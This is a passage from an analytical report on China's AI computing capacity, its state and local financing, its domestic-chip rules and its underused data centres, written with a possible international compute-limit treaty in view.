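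For now, officials can observe far more capacity than they can assign. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test platform that tracks the location, workload and use of computing resources. By spring 2026 it covered 1,370 EFLOPS, or about 72% of the country's AI capacity. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, described three stages for the network in China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). The first, a national database that updates in real time, was about 70% complete. In the second, over the next five years, the network would begin to coordinate jobs within companies or between firms that agree to cooperate. The third, in which jobs move among suppliers without the user knowing where they run, could take one or two decades.

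MIIT has its own monitoring system and announced in September that it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Such systems could provide part of the inventory that a compute limit would need, but they don't yet amount to a system for routing computing work centrally.

### Mixed chips, software and delay

The hardest obstacle to overcome is that the data centres contain different kinds of chip. Programs for Nvidia chips usually rely on Nvidia's own software, CUDA, while Huawei's Ascend chips use a rival system, CANN. Developers must adapt and test code written for one before it runs well on the other. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* (2025) suggests that MIIT may have to let customers choose their hardware. Spare Nvidia capacity would then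 be easier to sell than spare Huawei capacity.

Chinese institutions acknowledge the problem. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) lists mixed hardware in scattered places, slow transmission and poor matching of supply to demand as growing constraints on the industry. An earlier campaign by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology invited companies and research institutes to work on 22 computing technologies by 2026. Its task list includes software to manage different chips across regions and a system that can train steadily for 30 days on 10,000 chips, so the ministry evidently did not assume that training would be reliable even within a single site.

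Some computing work does divide well. Huanqiu (2026), a Chinese news site, describes a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs using both physical simulation and AI models. Researchers there cut a month's work to a week by sending each part to suitable machines. A company could likewise spread thousands of documents over many centres, because each document can be processed independently.

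Training one large model across distant sites is much harder, though not impossible, because the chips must keep combining their results. If two sites training a trillion-parameter model exchange one 16-bit number per parameter after every step, each exchange is 2 terabytes and would occupy a 400-gigabit-per-second line for 40 seconds. If a step takes 10 seconds to compute, the chips will spend most of their time waiting. An operator could lease more lines or let each site run many steps before combining results. Developers have made progress with the second method, but it adds complexity and may make training less efficient.

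Network delay is becoming less of an obstacle. Beijing wanted delays of 20 milliseconds or less for real-time services, and Tom's Hardware reported in 2025 that many western data centres missed that target. By 2026, Huanqiu reported, delays between the eight hubs had broadly fallen to 20 milliseconds, and the lowest was 12.4 milliseconds, from the Chengdu–Chongqing hub. However, the connection between hubs is only part of the route to a customer, and faster lines don't fix incompatible software.

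Better connections already let a model developer rent computing capacity from several suppliers and use it together over fast private lines, according to Fang Lei, whose company sells such capacity (China Securities Journal, 2026). He thinks customers should decide how to divide the work, because they care most about the cost. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told the same newspaper that matching jobs to capacity is a very complex optimisation problem, since a single job may need different resources at different stages. He also said that Tencent is short of computing power. Its capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, mainly because it couldn't get enough chips. A country can evidently have idle machines and a shortage of computing power at the same time if the idle machines are the wrong kind or in the wrong place.

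### What 2,185 EFLOPS could do

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing" capacity, meaning capacity suited to AI, at the end of June 2026, up 177% from the 788 EFLOPS that Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) gives for June 2025. A Chinese-language Xinhua report specifies that the 2026 figure is for FP16, the 16-bit format used to rate the H100, so it equals about 2.2 million H100s. The number of chips is probably higher, as many Chinese accelerators are slower. The report doesn't specify whether the total uses ratings for "sparse" calculations, in which a chip skips some of the zeros. For the H100, this doubles the rated speed.

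The director of the National Institute of Data Development gave a higher official figure in August, saying that capacity had reached 2,400 EFLOPS by the same date, 50.9% more than at the end of 2025 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). That growth rate implies 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, which matches MIIT's figure. The two counts agreed in December but were 215 EFLOPS apart six months later, perhaps because they include different facilities. The difference equals about 217,000 H100s, so a treaty that capped total capacity would first have to define what counts.

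None of these figures measures use. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a national "utilization rate" of 71.4%, but the Chinese term, 上架率, refers to the share of rack space that holds equipment, whether or not that equipment is in use.

The headline figure also says little about how large a model China can train. Suppose that all the chips could work on one model and achieved 40% of their rated speed. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the scale of Grok-3, would take:

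10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2,185 × 10^18) ≈ 114,000 seconds, or about 32 hours

No developer could do this, because the chips are of many kinds and belong to many owners in hundreds of places. The number of large sites is more informative. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) counts 52 facilities with more than 10,000 accelerators each. At the same 40% efficiency, the times for single installations are very different:

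| Installation | Rated speed | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siming centre, Xiamen | 2.2 EFLOPS | 13 days | 3.6 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 9.9 EFLOPS | 3 days | 293 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 99 EFLOPS | 7 hours | 29 days |
| China's whole stock, if it were one cluster | 2,185 EFLOPS | 19 minutes | 32 hours |

The Xiamen row is a generous estimate because it assumes 16-bit numbers and treats all the centre's capacity as a single machine. Most of the 52 large sites probably have chips slower than the H100, though some sites are well above the minimum size. The Zhengzhou centre has 60,000 domestic accelerators, according to Xinhua's *China activates its largest scientific intelligent computing cluster* (2026).

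The effect of a training threshold would depend heavily on where negotiators set it. At 10^24 FLOP, the level in the MIRI draft treaty, dozens of Chinese sites could probably exceed the limit within days or weeks, and even the small centre in Xiamen might do so in two weeks. At 10^26 FLOP, only the few sites with many tens of thousands of good chips would matter. A cap on total capacity would treat an EFLOPS scattered across many sites the same as one concentrated at a single site, although the concentrated capacity is much more useful for training a large model.

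MIIT's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS, about four and a half times the June 2026 figure. Reaching it would take growth of roughly 40% a year, far below the past year's 177%. The target may be cautious, or officials may expect chips and electricity to become harder to obtain. The target is a goal for construction, and nothing in TechNode's report suggests that it is also an upper limit.

### The Six Networks and the Five-Year Plan

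The network's political standing rose in April 2026, when a top-level decision made it one of the "Six Networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, underground urban pipes and logistics. According to the newspaper feature on the network, this raised compute from a support facility for one industry to something as basic as water and electricity. Xinhua describes the planned layout as "8+10+3", meaning the eight hubs and ten clusters of East Data West Computing, plus three zones for coordinating computing with electricity.

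An NDRC spokesperson said in June that market forces would play the decisive role in developing the network and that the commission would provide coordination and policy guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). The network's new standing therefore doesn't mean that the central government will pay for everything or run it.

The 15th Five-Year Plan also mixes state direction with markets. It calls for faster construction of the hub clusters, stronger national monitoring and scheduling, and joint planning of data centres and green electricity. It lets suitable regions outside the hubs develop "moderate" capacity for jobs that need quick responses, a partial concession to the case against moving everything west.

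The plan's wording on very large clusters is more tentative than some English versions suggest. *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual edition, translates 论证建设超大规模智算集群 as "conduct demonstration and construction" of such clusters, but 论证 here means studying whether a project is justified. The plan uses the same verb for a research station on the moon. MIIT's later plan for the communications industry goes further and, according to TechNode, calls for building clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators, some with 100,000 or more.

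The plan supports leasing computing capacity as well as government purchases of computing services. Schaefer, in DigiChina, connects the plan's promotion of public cloud services with waste in small, separate installations. She cites CAICT data that put China's cloud utilisation at about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States, and attributes the gap to years in which state firms and agencies ran their own machines.

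Buying services also changes who would lose from a compute limit. If a treaty restricts how a data centre can be used, a city that owns one still has the building, the chips and any debt, while a city that rents capacity can let the contract lapse and leave most of the loss with the supplier. In China, though, the supplier may well be a state telecom operator.

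## State telecom operators, state cloud and the public share of the bill

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom plan to spend about 81 billion yuan ($12 billion) on computing infrastructure in 2026. Customers' payments for phone, internet and cloud services will cover almost all of this, so little of it appears in any government budget. The state, which owns the companies, pays indirectly by forgoing dividends. Central government bonds, state funds and state banks may contribute far more by 2030, but the published figures are harder to interpret.

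### From phone bills to data centres

The central government controls each operator through an unlisted parent group under SASAC, and the parent controls a listed company. China Mobile's parent holds 68.67% of the listed company, according to China Mobile's *2026年半年度报告* (2026). A few other state firms also hold shares, such as the oil company CNPC with 0.19%.

A listed operator pays for a data centre much as it pays for a phone mast, by investing part of the cash left from subscribers' bills after wages and running costs. In 2025 China Mobile expected to fund its capital spending mainly from this operating cash flow.

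The accounts for the first nine months of 2026 support this. China Mobile's operations generated 185.3 billion yuan in cash, according to 李 (2026), in *中国移动前三季度净利同比降7.9%，云算力等其他业务收入增长近10%*. The company spent 103.3 billion on equipment and other long-term assets and paid about 102 billion in dividends. That was about 20 billion more than its operations generated, but it owed only 9.2 billion yuan in bank and other loans, against assets of 2.15 trillion. It presumably covered the gap from its investments, since it holds about 431 billion yuan of financial assets.

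The parent's share of those dividends was about 70 billion yuan, nearly twice what China Mobile plans to spend on computing networks this year. Parent groups normally pass only part of their profits on to the central budget. China Mobile could cut the dividend to build faster, and the state would then be paying for data centres by receiving less.

China Telecom borrows just as little. It had about 8.5 billion yuan of debt in June 2026 and 156.5 billion in accounts payable, which are in effect credit from its suppliers, according to China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

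China Unicom has been under more strain. The Standard's *China Unicom's H1 2026 profit falls 34.6pc as VAT rate rises* (2026) reports that its profit fell 34.6% in the first half of 2026 and that it declared no interim dividend. Its investment in compute rose by more than 80% over the same period. Operating cash flow was 32.9 billion yuan and total capital spending was 24.1 billion, so one cannot conclude that data-centre spending used up the money for a dividend. China Unicom (2026) attributes the fall in profit to value-added tax and the timing of staff costs. The tax change hurt the other operators too, so the state has been taxing these companies more while asking them to build more. All three reported lower profits again in their third-quarter results, according to 财新网.

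None of the three operators depends on AI for its survival. China Mobile earned 5.3 billion yuan from AI computing services in the first half of 2026, about 1% of its revenue, although this excludes rent from its AI data centres. A treaty that idled its AI chips would cost it money but would not threaten its ability to pay its debts. A halt to construction might cause more difficulty, because the value of its unfinished projects, which include phone networks, rose from 61.8 billion to 97.6 billion yuan between January and September.

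### What the three operators spend and own

The operators are paying for compute partly by spending less on traditional networks. Their combined capital spending will fall by about 9% in 2026 if they keep to their plans, while China Mobile's spending on computing networks rises by 62%.

| Operator | All capital spending, 2025 | Planned, 2026 | Of which compute, 2026 | AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
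| China Mobile | 150.9 bn yuan | 136.6 bn | 37.8 bn | 112.7 EFLOPS in June 2026, some of it rented |
| China Telecom | 80.4 bn yuan | 73 bn | about 25.6 bn | 70.8 EFLOPS of its own in June 2026 |
| China Unicom | 54.2 bn yuan | about 50 bn | at least 17.5 bn | 45 EFLOPS in March 2026 |
| Total | 285.5 bn yuan | about 260 bn | about 81 bn | about 229 EFLOPS |

China Mobile's plans come from Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power* (2026), and its 2025 total comes from its *2025 Annual Results*. China Unicom (2026) gives a budget of about 50 billion yuan, with more than 35% for compute. The China Telecom estimate is the weakest because it relies on a 35% share from an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *China Telecom to Boost AI Spending Amid Capex Cut and Slowing Growth* (2026). The summary also gives a 26% increase in compute spending, which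 is consistent with the 35% share, given that Ning puts the 2025 share at about a quarter, or 20 billion yuan.

The companies also define "compute" differently. China Mobile budgets 8.9 billion yuan separately for "smart networks", which would bring the table's total to about 90 billion yuan if it were included.

The operators' 229 EFLOPS is a little over a tenth of the national 2,185 EFLOPS, a modest share given their large role in the government's plans. This suggests that most of China's AI chips belong to someone else. The figures don't show how many belong to the state, because local governments and other state firms own data centres too.

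The operators have a larger presence as landlords. At the end of 2025 China Mobile offered outside customers more than 1.5 million standard racks of 2.5 kilowatts each, or about 3.75 gigawatts (GW). Its own AI capacity, 92.5 EFLOPS, was equivalent to about 94,000 H100s, which would need less than 0.1 GW. Chinese chips use more power for the same work, but even at four times the power they would need only about a tenth of what these racks can supply. Many of the racks hold ordinary servers, so the rack count is not a measure of the private AI chips in state-owned buildings, though there are surely some. China Mobile has also signed contracts for more than 7 GW of AI data centres, according to China Daily.

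### Tianyi Cloud

Tianyi Cloud, called China Telecom Cloud in the company's English-language reports, rents out servers, storage, AI chips and software. The state owns it through China Telecom. Its 2025 revenue was 120.7 billion yuan, 23% of China Telecom's total, according to the company's *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. The research firm IDC ranked it second in China in public cloud infrastructure (rented basic computing and storage). A ministry or state firm that moves to the cloud therefore has a large state-owned alternative to private providers such as Alibaba.

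Growth has slowed sharply, from 67.9% in 2023 to 17.1% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, according to Caixin Global's summary. It rose slightly to 7.8% in the first half of 2026, and China Telecom's revenue from AI computing, a much smaller business, rose 95%.

China Telecom also runs Xirang, a platform that assigns jobs to its own data centres and to those of other owners. In June 2026 it covered more than 20 kinds of chip and more than 118.8 EFLOPS of compute, of which 48 EFLOPS belonged to others. China Telecom has built four clusters of 10,000 processors each.

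The company reports that customers use 94% of its AI computing capacity. China Mobile's *2026 Interim Results* (2026) gives a rate above 90%, but only for resources already in service. Neither company defines its rate. Guang Yang, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Tomás in *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem* that the operators' AI data centres are less well used than competitors' centres with Nvidia chips, because customers find it slow and difficult to move their work to Chinese hardware. The operators and Yang could both be right if a chip counts as used once a customer has rented it, however little work it does.

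China Telecom's results allow a rough estimate of what AI capacity costs. It spent 32.4 billion yuan on all capital projects in the first half of 2026. If 35% of that went on compute, as in the plan for the full year, it spent about 11.3 billion while adding 24.8 EFLOPS of its own:

11.3 billion yuan ÷ 24.8 EFLOPS ≈ 460 million yuan per EFLOPS

China Mobile's AI computing revenue comes to about 100 million yuan a year per EFLOPS of average capacity during that half-year. On these figures, an operator would need about four and a half years to recover its investment, before paying for electricity and staff, and AI chips stay useful for only a few years. The true return may be better, because the calculation combines figures from two companies, leaves out capacity that China Mobile uses itself and counts some spending on ordinary servers. Even so, the calculation gives little reason to think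 that the operators are building AI capacity only because it is very profitable.

Government customers could improve those returns. Yang suggests starting with demand from publicly funded areas such as healthcare, transport and smart cities, to create a "closed loop from investment to revenue". China Mobile's cloud service for medical images already covers nearly 1,900 hospitals. When a public hospital rents computing from a state operator, its payment helps fund the operator's next servers. An estimate of public spending on compute should therefore include either the hospital's payment or the operator's investment, because including both would count the same money twice.

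### Two trillion or four trillion yuan

The best-known figure for the whole build-out is about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) carried the original report on 9 June, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a blueprint for a national network of data centres at that cost. China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms would run most of the sites.

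The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the money would come largely from central government borrowing and state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supply the rest. The $295bn total excludes private spending by Alibaba and Tencent. Bloomberg's sources cautioned that the plan was at an early stage and might change.

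Seven weeks later the NDRC gave a figure twice as large. Its spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said on 31 July that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang added that the sector relies mainly on investment by enterprises and has enormous room for private money.

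 "Enterprises" here is a broad term, since China Mobile is an enterprise as much as Alibaba is.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) argues that the 2 trillion yuan figure is not new. In January 2025 the NDRC, the National Data Administration and MIIT issued guidelines on national data infrastructure, and officials forecast at the time that the work would attract roughly 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years. Trivium also calls the sum "peanuts". It comes to about $60 billion a year, while the largest American cloud companies were on course to spend $760 billion in 2026.

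| Figure | Who gave it | What it covers | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | officials, January 2025 | data infrastructure over five years | all investors together |
| 2 trillion yuan | Bloomberg's sources, June 2026 | a national network of AI data centres over five years | mainly central government debt and state funds |
| 4 trillion yuan | NDRC, July 2026 | new direct investment in computing networks, 2026–30 | mainly enterprises, state-owned and private |
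| 3.8 trillion yuan | MIIT, September 2026 | information infrastructure to the end of 2030 | no breakdown |

Trivium is probably right about where the number came from, but Bloomberg's report still contains new information. The January 2025 forecast covered investment from every source, whereas Bloomberg described how the government might finance a particular network. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* adds that the target date for completing the network had moved from 2030 to 2028.

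The NDRC's 4 trillion yuan looks like a reasonable estimate of the full bill, and Bloomberg's 2 trillion looks more like a part of it. To reach MIIT's target of 9,800 EFLOPS in 2030, China must add about 8,200 EFLOPS to what it had at the end of 2025. At 460 million yuan per EFLOPS, the estimate from China Telecom's results, this would cost about 3.8 trillion yuan. Falling chip prices would lower the bill, and replacing old chips would raise it.

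Other totals are less useful. Bloomberg's rises above 5 trillion yuan if it includes the power grid. TelecomTV gives about 7 trillion for the Six Networks, but the NDRC expects 4 trillion for computing and another 5 trillion for underground pipes, or 9 trillion for those two alone. The 7 trillion must therefore cover a shorter period or a narrower list of projects.

Even 4 trillion yuan is about $118 billion a year, roughly a sixth of Bloomberg's figure of $725 billion for spending by four American companies in 2026. Data centres are cheaper to build in China, so the gap in capacity may be somewhat smaller than the gap in spending.

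### How much of the bill is public

"Public money" can mean three things here, and a compute limit would affect each of them differently.

Budget money includes the proceeds of government bonds. The ultra-long special government bonds in Bloomberg's account are central government debt for designated purposes, usually with terms of 20 years or more. They suit a building or a grid connection better than chips, which an owner might replace six times or more over the life of a 30-year bond. The central government would have to repay the bond even if a treaty stopped the data centre from operating, but it would do so from general revenue and would not need income from the data centre.

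The state telecom operators mostly spend their own money. If a limit left their data centres idle, the loss would appear as lower profits and dividends, and China Mobile's outside shareholders would bear almost a third of that company's loss.

Loans from state banks are public in a weaker sense. A private company that borrows from a state bank still owns its data centre and must repay the loan. The bank loses money only if the borrower defaults. No published breakdown shows how much of the 2 trillion yuan would be bank lending. The two largest operators hardly borrow, so most such loans would presumably go to other builders.

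Private spending gives a rough upper bound on the public share. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Tencent's capital spending was about 79 billion yuan in 2025, and press reports in late 2025 put ByteDance's planned spending for 2026 at about 160 billion. Together these come to about 366 billion yuan a year, roughly four and a half times what the state operators plan to spend on compute. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and include some foreign data centres and other assets. But if total investment averages 800 billion yuan a year, as the NDRC's forecast implies, these three companies alone could account for about 46% of it, leaving at most 54% for the state.

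The operators provide a lower bound. If they keep spending 81 billion yuan a year on compute, they will invest about 0.4 trillion by 2030, or 10% of the total. The public share in between depends mostly on how much of Bloomberg's 2 trillion comes from bonds and state funds:

| Assumption | Bonds, budgets and state funds | Operators' own money | Public share of 4 trillion yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The central plan brings no new public money | 0 | 0.4 trillion | 10% |
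| Bonds and state funds supply 60% of the 2 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 40% |
| Bonds and state funds supply all of the 2 trillion | 2 trillion | 0.4 trillion | 60% |

The 60% result is hard to reconcile with the spending of the three private companies, and Bloomberg's sources also expected some private capital. The 10% result can be right only if those sources are wrong about the financing. About 40% fits both Bloomberg's report and the NDRC's statement, since enterprises of all kinds would still supply 70% of the money. That figure is only a plausible middle value, because it assumes "largely" means 60%, which is one possible reading. The table also leaves out local governments' own spending and spending by other state firms, which would raise the share.

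State bank loans would increase the state's financial exposure without adding to what it owns. In the middle case, private companies would invest up to 2.4 trillion yuan. If they borrowed a quarter of that from state banks, another 0.6 trillion yuan, or 15% of the total, would be financed by state credit.

### The domestic-chip requirement

Public financing comes with conditions on what builders may buy. Under the plan Bloomberg described, Huawei and other local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. It is unclear whether this means 80% of spending, of chips or of computing capacity, and the difference could be large. If a data centre had 80 domestic chips and 20 foreign chips that were each three times as fast, the foreign chips would supply 60 of its 140 units of capacity, or 43%.

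Beijing had already tightened its rules on data-centre chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. In August it began requiring data centres to buy at least half of their chips from domestic suppliers. By November it had barred foreign AI accelerators from state-funded projects, and it reportedly told builders to remove Nvidia, AMD and Intel parts from sites less than 30% complete.

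A complete ban on foreign accelerators seems to make an 80% rule largely redundant. The rule may be meant to cover other components as well as chips, or to apply to centres that combine public and private money. Both measures are known only from press reports, so the exact legal position is uncertain, though the direction of policy is clear enough. In May 2026, nine Chinese AI chips, including models from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads, passed a domestic security review that opened sensitive sectors to them.

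The main difficulty is supply. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production process is running at more than 93% of capacity, and that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can assemble. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips in 2025. By one estimate, domestic suppliers will meet about 76% of Chinese demand for AI chips by 2030, slightly below the share the plan would require in its own data centres. Quality is also a problem. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia hardware for training after officials had steered it towards Huawei's.

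The requirement would turn public spending on data centres into a large and fairly secure market for Chinese chipmakers. If half of the 2 trillion yuan went on chips and servers and domestic firms received 80% of that, they would get about 160 billion yuan a year. That is around $24 billion, twice the $12 billion in processor revenue that Huawei projects for 2026. China Telecom also has a direct interest in some suppliers' success, because it has invested in the chip designers Moore Threads and MetaX.

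Huawei and SMIC would therefore lose future orders if China halted new data centres, even if the operators could manage without the extra capacity. While Chinese chips are scarce, private buyers might take some of what the state no longer bought. The US government has agreed to let Nvidia sell its older H200 chip in China, although deliveries had not begun by June 2026. If the H200 became widely available, Huawei would depend more on public orders, because private developers could choose it while state-funded centres could not.

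## Local-government subsidies and idle data centres

At the end of 2024 China had nearly 150 working AI data centres and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to a count in the state-run Science and Technology Daily that Irene and Nick cite. Cities, counties or provinces backed many of the projects, and some of the finished data centres stood largely empty. Local governments usually lower the cost of building and using a data centre rather than paying for it outright, and companies they own borrow much of the remaining money.

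### Why a city pays for compute

Local officials advance their careers partly by delivering growth and by building things that visibly serve the central government's priorities, and a data centre does both quickly. In Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026), the commentator Liu Xihe argues that Beijing wants self-reliance in computing, which a city can't easily show it has achieved. So officials report what they can count, such as money invested, racks installed and petaflops of capacity. Companies choosing where to run their models care more about reliability and the cost of each answer. On this account, centres are half-empty because officials followed their instructions too faithfully.

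Guizhou shows how an official could benefit from an investment that does much less for residents. The province's economy grew by an average of 7.4% a year over the past decade, but its wage growth was the second lowest in the country, according to Taiwanese researchers quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s AI ambitions hum in Guizhou’s hills* (2026). Building data centres adds to GDP even if no one later rents the machines. People living near the Gui'an data centres told the reporters about better roads and jobs closer to home, though the article also notes that China tightly controls dissent over central policy.

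Competition between provinces adds to the pressure. Shaanxi was not a hub of East Data West Computing, but it built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks in the hope of becoming one, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*. China has 293 prefecture-level cities, and Liu cites a count of 119 cities that name AI in their five-year plans for 2026–30 and 113 that name chips.

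### How local governments pay

Land is the cheapest thing a city can offer. The state owns urban land in China, and local governments sell the right to use it for several decades. A city that wants a data centre can charge less for a site than it would charge a housing developer. The cost is income the city never receives, so it rarely appears in lists of subsidies. The sites can be large. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Dongguan, in Guangdong, plans a 9,000-acre computing park on a barren island in the town of Shatian, with 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) of investment by 2030.

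The Strategist also lists rent reductions, tax benefits and help with housing, without giving amounts. Relief from profit tax is worth most to profitable companies, so it probably does more to attract companies like Tencent or Huawei than to rescue a loss-making municipal centre.

Electricity discounts are better documented. In November 2025 China began cutting power bills by up to 50% for data centres that use domestic chips. These chips need more electricity for the same work, and a 50% discount would offset a doubling of power use. If electricity is about 5% of a large AI centre's cost over three years, the full discount saves about 2.5% of the total. The Strategist treats the discounts as further evidence of weak demand, but support for Chinese chipmakers is at least as plausible an explanation, since a centre using Nvidia chips would not qualify even if it were idle.

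With compute vouchers, a city pays part of a company's bill for renting computing time, which also helps the owner of the data centre. Cities have issued them since 2023, and Shanghai, Beijing and Chengdu offer better terms than most western cities. According to Sixth Tone, a new data centre in Zhengzhou has given free vouchers to local technology firms.

Lian reports that Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for computing and AI, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for vouchers that help firms pay for AI models. China Mobile earns very roughly 100 million yuan a year from each EFLOPS of AI capacity. If the compute vouchers covered half of every bill at that price, they would support the rental of about one of the city's more than 125 EFLOPS. Vouchers on this scale may help start-ups, but they are too small to fill the city's data centres.

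Local guidance funds can pay for physical infrastructure as well as shares in companies. Jiujiang has a 2 billion yuan fund and had invested 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly in power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026). The city also subsidises computing and electricity. Hohhot has a 3 billion yuan fund for similar purposes.

The remaining tools are forms of debt. Local governments issue special-purpose bonds to fund particular projects, whose revenue is supposed to repay the debt. Beijing sets a quota for these bonds, which don't count towards a local government's ordinary budget deficit. Like the central government's long-term bonds, they can outlast the chips they pay for by many years. Bond totals usually combine data centres with other infrastructure, so the amount spent on AI chips is hard to establish.

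A local government financing vehicle is a company that a city or county owns and uses to borrow for public projects. Jinan's vehicle is developing a municipal computing network designed for clusters of 100,000 chips. Zhangjiakou's vehicle signed a ten-year cooperation agreement in 2022 with the data-centre company Chindata, which gets most of its revenue from ByteDance, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*.

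These companies have their own reasons to want data centres. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (心智观察所, 2026), a commentary also published on Huxiu, explains that a finished centre goes onto a state company's balance sheet as an asset and can then help it obtain bank credit and policy funding. It compares this to property development. The comparison is limited because AI chips will not hold their value for decades, as land may.

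### Where projects go wrong

China had 458 tenders related to AI computing centres in 2024, some of them from counties. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments tend to build without studying the market because they expect government bodies and state firms to become customers. The Reuters report, carried by Malay Mail (2025), also found that over 100 data-centre projects had collapsed in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

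Some builders run out of money. At the start of 2026, Nongshang Environment stopped all work at a computing centre in Guangzhou because its shareholders had not paid in the capital they owed.

A finished building then needs chips. Liu estimates that SMIC's most advanced production line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, while Chinese buyers want at least 4.2 million domestic ones. Large technology companies compete for the same supply, so a county with a new hall does not get chips first. In one western computing park, less than 20% of the racks are filled in a new hall designed for 100,000 domestic chips. Other western sites have plenty of equipment, but it is the wrong kind. In March 2026, a newspaper under MIIT complained that some of the hubs still consisted mostly of general-purpose computing, which is of little use for training AI models.

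A cluster's usefulness also depends on its connections and software. 心智观察所 suggests that 1,000 chips with slow connections and crude scheduling software may achieve less than 200 well-tuned ones. Customers used to Nvidia chips may also spend more on adapting their code than they save on cheaper rental.

Many centres were planned in 2023 and 2024, when cities expected a rush of companies training their own large models. Most companies have since found that they only need to run or adapt an existing model. Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, described the resulting mismatch at a conference in November 2026, saying that "surplus and shortage of computing power exist at the same time," according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*. By his account, training needs large clusters, while inference can use small groups of chips.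 Capacity is tight at busy hours and idle at others, with no cheaper off-peak price to even out demand. Customers are also in places that lack power, rather than where power is cheap.

Local support can also succeed. Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia has cheap electricity and is less than two hours from Beijing by fast train, and it has attracted Apple, Huawei and other large customers. Goldman Sachs calls it one of the largest AI computing clusters in the Asia-Pacific region. Liu reports a tenfold expansion, from 1.2 GW in 2025 to 12.5 GW in June 2026, but only the later figure includes planned capacity, so it is safer to conclude only that builders have very large plans there.

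### How much capacity is idle

Estimates of idle capacity vary widely, partly because "utilisation" has several meanings. 心智观察所 lists five: whether the racks hold equipment, whether the equipment is switched on, how hard the chips are working, how much of that work advances a training run, and whether customers are paying. Zheng prefers to count only productive work.

The best-known individual case is a centre that Science and Technology Daily described, more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. It had filled less than 50% of its racks, and the installed servers were less than 30% used. Together these mean that less than 15% of the planned capacity was doing any work:

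0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

The centre was designed for about 1,000 chips and cost more than 30 million yuan a year to operate. At full use, each chip would cost about 3.4 yuan per hour of work. At 15% use, the figure is about 23 yuan, excluding the price of the hardware.

One centre can't represent the country, but wider estimates point in the same direction:

| Period | What the figure covers | Result | Where reported |
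|---|---|---|---|
| Published 2024 | processor use on privately held servers | under 5% | The Star |
| Mid-2025 | data centres, as estimated by four sources | 20–30% | Malay Mail |
| 2025 | hours of AI chip time used, as a share of hours supplied | 36.8% | Huxiu |
| Reported in 2026 | average use of AI computing centres | about 30% | Huxiu |

The 5% figure comes from the State Information Centre, a body affiliated with the NDRC, and appears in The Star's *Tech war* (2024). It refers to ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips. The claim that 80% of China's data centres may be idle, which a JPMorgan report made popular in 2026, has a similar problem. 心智观察所 objects that the estimate lumps together AI centres, cloud computing, supercomputers and ordinary server hosting.

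CAICT's utilisation figure of 36.8% has the clearest method. The institute counted about 3.8 billion hours of AI chip time supplied in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion of them. But about 434,000 chips running all year could supply 3.8 billion hours. National AI capacity in mid-2025 was equivalent to about 800,000 H100s, and the actual number of chips was probably higher. CAICT must therefore have left out a large part of the country's stock, perhaps the chips that companies such as Alibaba keep for their own use.

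The 30% average comes from a research institute belonging to the server maker Inspur. It could depend heavily on whether Inspur weighted the centres by capacity. Suppose nine small centres have one EFLOPS each and are 20% used, while one large centre has 50 EFLOPS and is 95% used. The unweighted average for the ten centres is 27.5%, but 84% of their combined capacity is in use. Liu presents Inspur's figure as an average for computing centres, so many small, empty ones could be pulling it down.

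This would help explain why Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any of its cloud's chips are idle. The state telecom operators also report utilisation rates above 90%. The evidence for widespread idleness is fairly strong for small and medium-sized local centres, but it does not show that China as a whole has more good AI chips than it can use. Tencent's continuing shortage is evidence against a national surplus.

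### Whether use rose in 2026

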